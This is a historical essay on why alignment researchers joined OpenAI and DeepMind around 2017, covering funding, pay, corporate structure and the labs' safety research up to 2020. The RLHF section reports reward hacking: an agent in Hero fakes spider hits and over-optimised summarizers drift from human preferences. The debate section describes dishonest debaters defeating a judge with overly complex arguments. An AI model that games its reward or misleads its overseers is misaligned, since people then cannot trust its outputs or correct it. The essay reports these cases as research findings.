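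He thought that even if alignment was not extremely hard, there was a reasonable chance that people would fail at it because "we just don't do a very good job during crunch time". An experienced team would help in that case. If the problem was so hard that it needed big new ideas, the team could test them and get the lab to adopt them. This is a strong argument for having alignment researchers in a lab, but he was recalling in 2021 why he had stayed, which doesn't show that he joined for the same reason four years earlier.

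Parts of the idea were circulating by 2017. Amodei told Wiblin that some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. If so, slowing AI down would only postpone the "crunch period". He also valued his friendships with some of DeepMind's founders, because people who know each other can work out disagreements and are less likely to race. He was unsure how well this would work once many more organizations were involved.

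Jeffrey Ladish, a commenter on Hoffman's post, thought that safety researchers would gain credibility by making real progress in machine learning. He thought whoever built AGI would have to take safety research seriously, and he doubted that MIRI or FHI could persuade them to, because neither could produce anything as convincing to AI researchers as an advance in machine learning. Hoffman doubted that credibility would lead to much alignment work. He thought researchers might only learn to treat "AI safety" as a prestigious phrase, and that OpenAI was already weakening its meaning by implying that giving everyone access to AI was a safety measure.

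### The objections of 2015 to 2017

Critics had objected to OpenAI from the start. Hoffman pointed readers to "Should AI Be Open?", a 2015 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, for the argument that sharing a technology with extreme destructive potential could be extremely harmful.

Hoffman himself argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, it gave DeepMind a close competitor. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could stop and check its work, but two close rivals might each skip safety steps for fear that the other would finish first. Publishing the results would also help other competitors, some of them less careful. If the research was not relevant, which he thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, attention and talented people away from groups like MIRI and FHI. He had not found anyone worried about AI risk who would defend the original plan for OpenAI as their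 own opinion.

Several commenters thought Hoffman had the facts wrong. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed, so the field had never had only two competitors. Andrew Schreiber argued that AlphaGo had done far more to start a race, because its victories at Go had humiliated countries in Asia where the game had deep cultural roots. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind's lead.

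Christiano replied, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He agreed that coordination generally becomes harder as the number of groups grows, but thought a well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve matters as to make them worse. To him, the main question was whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were in Musk's place and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would have left AI to them and hoped for the best.

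Christiano thought that publishing research in 2017 would have little effect on who could compete later, because future competitors would depend more on hardware and skilled people than on old results. He accepted that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem, and he wished OpenAI had explained itself differently. Another commenter noted that Sutskever and Brockman had said OpenAI would not release dangerous work.

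He had less of an answer to the charge that OpenAI was a distraction. He repeated his case for studying alignment in machine learning systems, but agreed that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the time. Hoffman thought it more likely than not that MIRI was right and AGI would need a different kind of safety work. In that case, people drawn to OpenAI would solve an easier problem and call it the harder one. This objection therefore depended on the same dispute about prosaic AI, which neither of them could resolve.

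Sarah Constantin worried that people had an incentive to believe alignment was much like ordinary machine learning, since they could then move into it from a good career and back again without losing anything. She called this belief "a dangerously seductive meme" because people would like it to be true whether or not it was. She expected the real problem to require new fields of mathematics or computer science. The interviews support her point about incentives. Amodei told listeners that safety researchers learned the same skills as other machine learning researchers and would have excellent, well-paid options if they left. This is a reason to check the recruits' arguments carefully, though their belief may be correct even if it was convenient.

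Much of this criticism concerned whether OpenAI should exist. Someone deciding whether to work there in 2017 faced a narrower question, because the lab would continue whether or not they joined. One commenter thought safety-minded employees had already made its commitment to openness mostly nominal. A recruit might still do harm by making AI advance faster. Amodei said his work might speed up progress, but probably not by much. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that people worried too much about working on capabilities and should concentrate on building their skills.

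Christiano made the argument in more detail in 2021, saying that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be a small part of a large field, whereas he made up a much larger share of the effort on alignment. Someone in the same discussion replied that if alignment researchers understood something important about AI that most of the field had missed, they might speed up AI progress far out of proportion to their numbers. Christiano also said his work might have done harm in other ways, by making irresponsible projects look respectable or by making AI useful enough that companies deployed it sooner.

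### Whether anyone considered founding a nonprofit

There appears to be no record of whether any of these five people considered starting a nonprofit and decided against it. Ziegler compared two existing employers, and Leike compared FHI with DeepMind. Amodei discussed labs and universities, and mentioned MIRI and FHI mainly to say that they did less machine learning.

Leike came closest to the subject when the interviewer asked whether people should join places like DeepMind or work on safety outside them, alone or in like-minded groups. He answered that people who tried to become independent researchers early on tended not to succeed, and that they should first learn to do research by an established route such as a PhD. This advice was for beginners and did not address whether someone with his training should start an organization. He also thought the shortage of skilled people was much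 larger than the shortage of money, so he probably did not see funding as the main obstacle.

In 2018, when asked about creating new organizations, Christiano said he preferred to have few groups building advanced AI, because each new one made agreement harder. He saw no such problem with groups working only on alignment, and thought the choice between expanding an existing group and starting a new one should depend on other things. Bergal noted that while at OpenAI, Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, an independent organization working on related ideas.

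The silence is weak evidence either way, because the interviews were mostly about how to get hired. They do show that some recruits were more likely than others to have founded something. Ziegler wanted to join a team because he had no research program of his own. Christiano had already published his, so he is the most plausible case among the five of OpenAI's hiring preventing or delaying the founding of a nonprofit.

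## Grants, salaries and OpenAI's nonprofit status

If Christiano had wanted to start a nonprofit in 2016 or 2017, Open Philanthropy would have been the obvious funder to approach. It had made AI risk a major priority for 2016, and between August 2016 and October 2017 it announced large grants to four institutions doing or supporting alignment research.

| Recipient | Type of institution | Date | Grant | Per year |
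|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | University center, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million |
| MIRI | Nonprofit | September 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit frontier lab | March 2017 | $30 million over three years | $10 million |
| FHI | University institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Mostly for reserves |
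| MIRI | Nonprofit | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million |

OpenAI received eight times as much per year as MIRI did even after MIRI's increase.

### Why OpenAI received the most

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement, with $10 million a year that OpenAI could spend as it liked and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

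Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of alignment research, wanted close ties with companies or institutes that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and were explicitly trying to build transformative AI. By this it meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It hoped its partnership with OpenAI would make safety research more respectable and improve the career options of people who wanted to do it, and so it was helping to make lab jobs more attractive.

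When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also said that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important labs largely because of its technical advisers' views. All this makes it hard to treat the grant as an independent judgment of OpenAI's merits, though it doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

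Ben Hoffman, who had already criticized OpenAI's existence, objected to the grant as well. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought the money was nominal for OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI must have wanted a public endorsement from a funder that cared about safety. OpenAI's accounts cast doubt on the claim that the money was nominal. It received $33.2 million in contributions in 2017, so if the first $10 million of the grant arrived that year, it made up almost a third of the total. Hoffman could still be right about the endorsement, since OpenAI could benefit from both the endorsement and the money.

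### Doubts about MIRI

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research much more closely. MIRI submitted five recent results in agent foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, who handled AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program and its relevance.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience with machine learning, and that its undiplomatic way of communicating had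 put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

The four advisers were Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had all co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were judging a rival to their own approach, although the outside reviewers were also unimpressed, and Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. To limit conflicts of interest, Open Philanthropy avoided older papers that Christiano might have worked on. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a fair review of good work might also have been unfavorable.

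Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It still gave $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to alignment early and partly because its assessment might be wrong. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date.

Open Philanthropy also thought that funding MIRI would generally not draw researchers away from places where they would do more good, "such as top AI labs". It based this on an intuition that safety research works best close to cutting-edge capabilities research, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew what the labs' safety work would produce. A new nonprofit outside the labs would have had to persuade funders who shared that intuition.

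A year later, a positive review from an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety helped to change the size of the grant. The researcher was very positive about MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy was still skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and it made further grants of $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

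### FHI and CHAI

FHI's grant was mainly meant to make its finances more predictable. FHI spent about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and had only £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. It planned to add £1 million to the reserves and use the rest to support junior staff. It could then offer jobs without waiting to hear about grants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) praised Bostrom's work and the collaboration with DeepMind, but noted that FHI's junior researchers received little guidance and that its expertise in machine learning was limited.

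CHAI is the clearest case of a grant creating a new institution. Stuart Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, within two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers. In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of almost $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

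### What $10 million a year could pay for

Farquhar's rough figure for a lab researcher is $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. MIRI's cost in 2016 was about $250,000 per researcher. At those rates, a donor giving $10 million a year could support about 33 alignment researchers at a lab or 40 at MIRI.

The difference is small because a nonprofit also has to pay for managers, offices and fundraising. MIRI hoped eventually to employ 13 to 17 researchers on $3 million to $4 million a year, which would lower the cost only to about $235,000 per researcher.

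Farquhar's figure was probably too low for OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017 and had about 55 staff in the middle of that year, which works out to roughly $520,000 per person. At that cost, $10 million would pay for 19 people. Part of the difference comes from the kind of research, since a nonprofit running equally large experiments would also need to buy a lot of computing.

Finding alignment researchers would have been harder than paying them, because so few people worked on alignment full-time. OpenAI expected to have three people on its safety team in 2017. At $300,000 each, they would have cost less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's annual payment, so most of the grant must have been spent on something else or saved until the team grew.

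### Pay at OpenAI and MIRI

American nonprofits have to publish tax filings that list what they pay their leaders and highest-paid employees. The news organization ProPublica collects these filings. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give the following figures, which exclude benefits:

| Person | Position | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director, OpenAI | $1,900,000 | $748,908 |
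| John Schulman | Senior researcher, OpenAI | $275,000 | $718,728 |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | $175,000 | $264,201 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder and researcher, MIRI | $122,490 | $125,000 |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, MIRI | $70,000 | $70,000 |

In 2017 Schulman earned about ten times as much as Soares, who ran MIRI. Some of the previous year's figures are unusual because they include signing bonuses. Metz reported that Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI recruited from Google in March 2016, received more than $800,000. Even these sums may have been below the market rate, because a nonprofit cannot offer stock options. Sutskever said that he and others had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid them.

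The filings contain little information about alignment researchers. Amodei first appears in 2018, when OpenAI paid him $384,167, but by then he was a research director. Christiano does not appear. The people in the table were among OpenAI's leaders and best-known scientists, and a newcomer to the safety team may have earned much less.

Soares's salary is also a poor guide to what MIRI would pay a recruit. In its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) told software engineers and other strong candidates for its research team that it was generally happy to pay whatever salary they needed. It paid one employee, Edward Kmett, $428,513 in 2019, more than Amodei had earned at OpenAI the year before. An established nonprofit could therefore match a lab salary for a few people, but a founder with one year's funding could hardly promise that to a whole team.

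### OpenAI as a nonprofit

Researchers who joined OpenAI before 2019 joined a nonprofit. Donors funded its work, and its employees held no shares that would rise in value if it succeeded. Amodei and Christiano could reasonably have seen this as a reason to prefer it to a Google subsidiary such as DeepMind. But nonprofit status only restricts what an organization can do with its money, and OpenAI spent most of its effort on capabilities research. An alignment researcher could therefore join a nonprofit and still be working at a frontier lab rather than an independent organization.

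In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter on how it intended to pursue its mission. OpenAI worried that the last stages of building AGI might become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

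The promise addressed Hoffman's fear that OpenAI would add to a race with DeepMind, but it was difficult to enforce. The Charter did not say who would judge another project's values or estimate its chances, so OpenAI's leaders could always conclude that a rival did not qualify. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have any influence, which gave it a reason to keep up with its rivals until one qualified. The first alignment recruits, including Amodei and Christiano, had joined more than a year earlier, so the promise cannot explain why they came, though it may have reassured later applicants.

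In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped-profit" (OpenAI 2019). OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form would let it raise the money while protecting its mission. The new company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit.

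The nonprofit's board, which still included Karnofsky, controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

The new company could also offer employees startup-like equity, which OpenAI could not do before. This made it harder for nonprofits to compete on pay. It also gave safety researchers a financial stake in the company whose systems they were supposed to make safe, although the cap limited what they could gain.

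In 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

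OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles no longer mention stepping aside for a safer project. OpenAI instead anticipates that it may need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, including the original promise to step aside.

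### Whether a new founder could have raised money

By late 2017, donors were willing to give alignment groups more than those groups could quickly spend. MIRI's fundraiser that year brought in $2.5 million, twice its most ambitious target. MIRI (2018) reported that about two-thirds of this came in cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum. In all of 2017, MIRI received $5.9 million and spent $2.1 million. It had planned to spend more, but several researchers left and its team grew less than expected.

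MIRI told its longtime supporters that this might be a better year than usual to consider other projects, though it knew of none where extra money would do more good. Its spending then grew quickly. MIRI (2018) put it at $3.5 million for 2018 and expected $4.8 million in 2019.

Some smaller and newer groups also received grants. In July 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) received $403,890, mostly to hire people to help CHAI with tasks such as web development, event planning and programming. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on such services. The forecasting project AI Impacts received $100,000 over two years, which Open Philanthropy paid through MIRI. Neither organization mainly did technical alignment research.

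A new technical nonprofit would have had particular difficulty with funding. Open Philanthropy often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organization's budget, and a new group would have had few other sources of income. Open Philanthropy's criticisms of MIRI and FHI suggest that it would also have worried about inexperienced researchers working without close supervision. Funding was also uncertain from year to year. In his guest post for AI Impacts, Farquhar warned that the academic grants supporting FHI and the Future of Life Institute's grantees would run out in 2018, though he thought other funding might appear in time.

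These obstacles would have mattered less to Christiano. Open Philanthropy already trusted him to review other people's research, and his plan to work on machine learning systems addressed its main objection to MIRI. It would have had to disclose Karnofsky's friendship with him, as it had disclosed similar ties when it funded OpenAI, but the OpenAI grant shows that such ties did not rule out funding. Christiano could probably have raised enough for a small team in 2017, so a lack of money is unlikely to be why he chose to work at OpenAI.

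## What the lab safety teams did from 2017 to 2020

Some of the people who joined OpenAI and DeepMind expected to do research there that would have been difficult at a nonprofit or a university. The papers they published over the next four years help to test that expectation. Their first experiments were cheap and used published methods, but by 2020 OpenAI's safety researchers were working with large language models that their colleagues had trained, and few outside groups had anything comparable.

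### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 safety researchers at the two labs published a joint experiment, which some of Amodei's colleagues regarded as ordinary machine learning. The researchers trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them a score (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Instead, people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one they preferred. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown took part at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg at DeepMind (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017, *Learning through human feedback*).

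A person could supply the reward by hand, but these systems practice for hundreds or thousands of hours, and nobody can watch all of that. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The process works like this:

1. The system acts in the game or simulation.
2. The software selects two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
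3. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
4. The reward model adjusts its estimates to fit all the choices so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to earn more of the estimated reward.

All of this happens at the same time, so people keep judging new behavior as the system changes.

The reward model learns only from people's choices, so the researchers needed a rule connecting choices to rewards. They assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends on the total estimated reward in each clip, R(A) and R(B):

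P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the difference between the totals matters, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If the person chooses B, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to B, which is 1.31. If the person had chosen A, the penalty would have been only 0.31. After a choice of B, training reduces the penalty by lowering the estimated rewards for what happened in clip A and raising those for clip B. If the totals move to 1.6 and 1.4, the predicted chance of A falls to 55%.

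People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed that one choice in ten was random. In the example, this lowers the first prediction from 73% to 71%. They also averaged the estimates of three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most. Choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks.

For the robots, people compared 700 pairs of clips per task, and the systems did nearly as well as ones trained on the real score. For the Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the standard algorithm with the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. People spent between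 30 minutes and five hours on each task. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They had no ready-made reward for that task.

The method was less reliable when people gave all their feedback at the start. In Pong, one system learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally forever. Leike later told the Future of Life Institute about a similar failure in the game Hero, where players earn points by shooting spiders. The system stood close to a spider, began to fire and then turned away. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward, so the system could repeat this indefinitely. Both failures were examples of reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and people could correct them by continuing to give feedback.

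Very little of this required a lab's money. Training a system on one Atari game took about a day and roughly $25 of rented computing, and the labeling would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A thousand such runs, including labeling, would have cost about $61,000, and MIRI spent $2.1 million that year. The team took its reinforcement learning algorithms and most of their settings from published work, and other researchers had already trained simpler systems on people's comparisons.

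Skilled staff probably mattered more. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as making the approach work with deep reinforcement learning, which many people at the labs understood. But a university group with the same skills, or a nonprofit that managed to hire such people, could also have done the experiment.

### Three proposals for supervising stronger systems

Comparisons are useful only if people can tell which behavior is better. Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognize one, but may be unable to judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network. In 2018 the two teams published three proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

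Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. At first its answers are random, so the person does all the work, but later the person mainly coordinates the copies. If all goes well, the finished system approximates what a huge team of people could work out together. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person time.

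Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested this on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the place of the person. The system learned almost as quickly as one that was given the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The tests showed that the training process could be stable, but the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown that people can break up real problems in a useful way.

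*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems give competing answers and take turns arguing, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. If one recommends a vacation in Bali, the other can point out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know any of this beforehand. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said people would have to test this claim.

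Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could use a debate to supervise a much stronger system. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

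They called this an analogy, because real systems do not debate perfectly. In their one experiment, two programs revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, to argue about which digit it was. When the classifier saw six pixels, the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Christiano and Beth Barnes continued the work, and in December 2020 they described a serious problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater can't find the mistake, despite knowing the argument is wrong. Researchers were still studying debate years later. Irving co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

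*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. People use the 2017 method to train a system on a task they can judge, and that system then helps them judge a harder task. For instance, someone training an AI to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every book before choosing between them. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, and people can train them first because each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification. It relies on evaluation being easier than doing the task, and they did not know whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow with each step. They also thought reward hacking might be the approach's greatest weakness, and stressed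 that they were proposing research questions rather than a plan certain to work.

None of these ideas depended on a lab's resources in 2018. Leike and colleagues reported no new experiment, and one of them, David Krueger, was an intern from the Montreal institute Mila. The amplification and debate experiments used puzzles and small images that a university could easily have handled. Ought, an independent organization with Christiano on its board, was also studying how people could break difficult tasks into manageable pieces. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this approach closely related to debate.

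The labs could help more with the next stage. Irving and colleagues wanted people to judge debates in ordinary language, but dialogue systems still performed far below human level.

### The move to language models

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next word) trained on text from the web. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the 2017 method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labelers chose the best of four pieces of text, and a reward model learned from their choices.

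A language model can get a high estimated reward by writing nonsense that the reward model was never trained on. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model was more likely than the original GPT-2 to write a text. A news summary that became ten times as likely lost 0.23 points, on a scale where the rewards for GPT-2's own summaries had a standard deviation of 1. In a test without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words.

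With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and labelers preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. These made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the original text. The researchers had not quite wanted this copying, but the labelers rewarded it, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

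A programming error trained the model to write text that labelers would rate lowest instead of highest, though still in natural English. The researchers had told the labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

At the same time, Böhm, Gao and colleagues at TU Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University did similar work. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), they trained a reward model on 2,500 summaries that people had already rated, then used it to train systems whose summaries people rated above those of the best existing systems. They did not adjust the language model they built on, BERT, partly because they had so little data and partly because this needed a lot of computing. Ziegler and colleagues could pay for far more labels and train a larger model, and the code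 they released worked only with a version of GPT-2 about a sixth the size of the one they trained. University researchers could therefore use the method, though they would have found it harder to match the scale.

In 2020 OpenAI returned to summaries with better data and much larger models. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected labels in large batches, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and checked their work regularly. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The team gathered almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained models of the same type as GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model.

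Their main result was that a small model trained with human feedback could outperform a much larger one trained without it. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but after the team adjusted for length, people still preferred the best model's summaries about 65% of the time.

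The team did not test spending the same money on more human-written examples, so the result doesn't show that comparisons were the best use of labelers' time. The team also found that too much training against the reward model made the summaries worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The case for needing a lab is strongest for this work. The final training of a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. Even at ten times the daily price of the 2017 experiment, that would have cost about $80,000, which a well-funded nonprofit could have paid. A nonprofit would have had more trouble getting a suitable language model and people who could work with it. Colleagues at OpenAI had trained the starting models, and others maintained the computers and wrote faster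 code for them. Larger models also gave better results. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% for doubling the number of comparisons.

### How the teams grew

OpenAI's safety team had two people in mid-2017, but by September 2020 its Reflection Team alone had at least seven: Christiano, who led it, Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss. Stiennon and colleagues credited the summarization project to this team and thanked Irving, who had led the team earlier, for his guidance on previous versions of the project. Chris Olah had also moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he led research on interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI's total safety staff was therefore larger, but the company does not appear to have published the number.

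Leike told the Future of Life Institute that by December 2019, DeepMind's technical AGI safety team had three parts. One modeled what incentives an AI system would have in different situations. Another observed the behavior of DeepMind's most advanced systems and looked inside their networks to learn how they made decisions. The third, Leike's group, worked on reward modeling. People elsewhere in the company studied related topics such as fairness and resistance to misleading inputs, so any headcount depends on who is included. No headcount for the team in 2019 or 2020 appears to be public.

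Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked on the safety team before moving to OpenAI in 2021. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind around 2020, after a PhD at Berkeley, where he had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Olah, by contrast, had come from another industrial lab.

Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that the safety team had trouble recruiting. Legg had founded both that team and a secretive "AGI team", which trained AI systems to control characters in virtual worlds. Both teams took AGI much more seriously than most of DeepMind did, and Ngo thought this put candidates off. The safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine learning background. The AGI team consisted mostly of research engineers, because few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI. This is one person's recollection, and although Ngo was there at the time, he is now a strong critic of the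 labs' safety work.

If he is right, DeepMind's safety team may have depended more on people who already cared about alignment than on the company's usual applicants. A new nonprofit would have wanted the same people, which would make competition for staff more likely even though DeepMind made few hires.

Ngo's account also gives little support to the hope that safety researchers would influence a lab simply by working there. He recalled that by 2018 Hassabis had almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. In 2019 Leike argued in a presentation to the safety team that AGI might be only about six years away. Ngo thought almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed, apart from Legg.

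### Safety researchers and the scaling of language models

At OpenAI, safety researchers had a large influence on the lab's main research program. According to Ngo, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1. Amodei then pushed to build the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led an effort to use 10,000 graphics processors for GPT-3. He and Wu co-wrote the papers on both models. Tom Brown, who had taken part in the 2017 experiment, was first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Ziegler was a co-author.

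Amodei justified this partly as safety research. In a 2019 interview, which Ngo quotes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei said he wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". He, Irving and Christiano had written in 2018, before GPT-2 existed, that their eventual goal was debate in ordinary language, so he did not invent this justification after OpenAI had built the models. It may not have been his only reason, and Ngo understood that he also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

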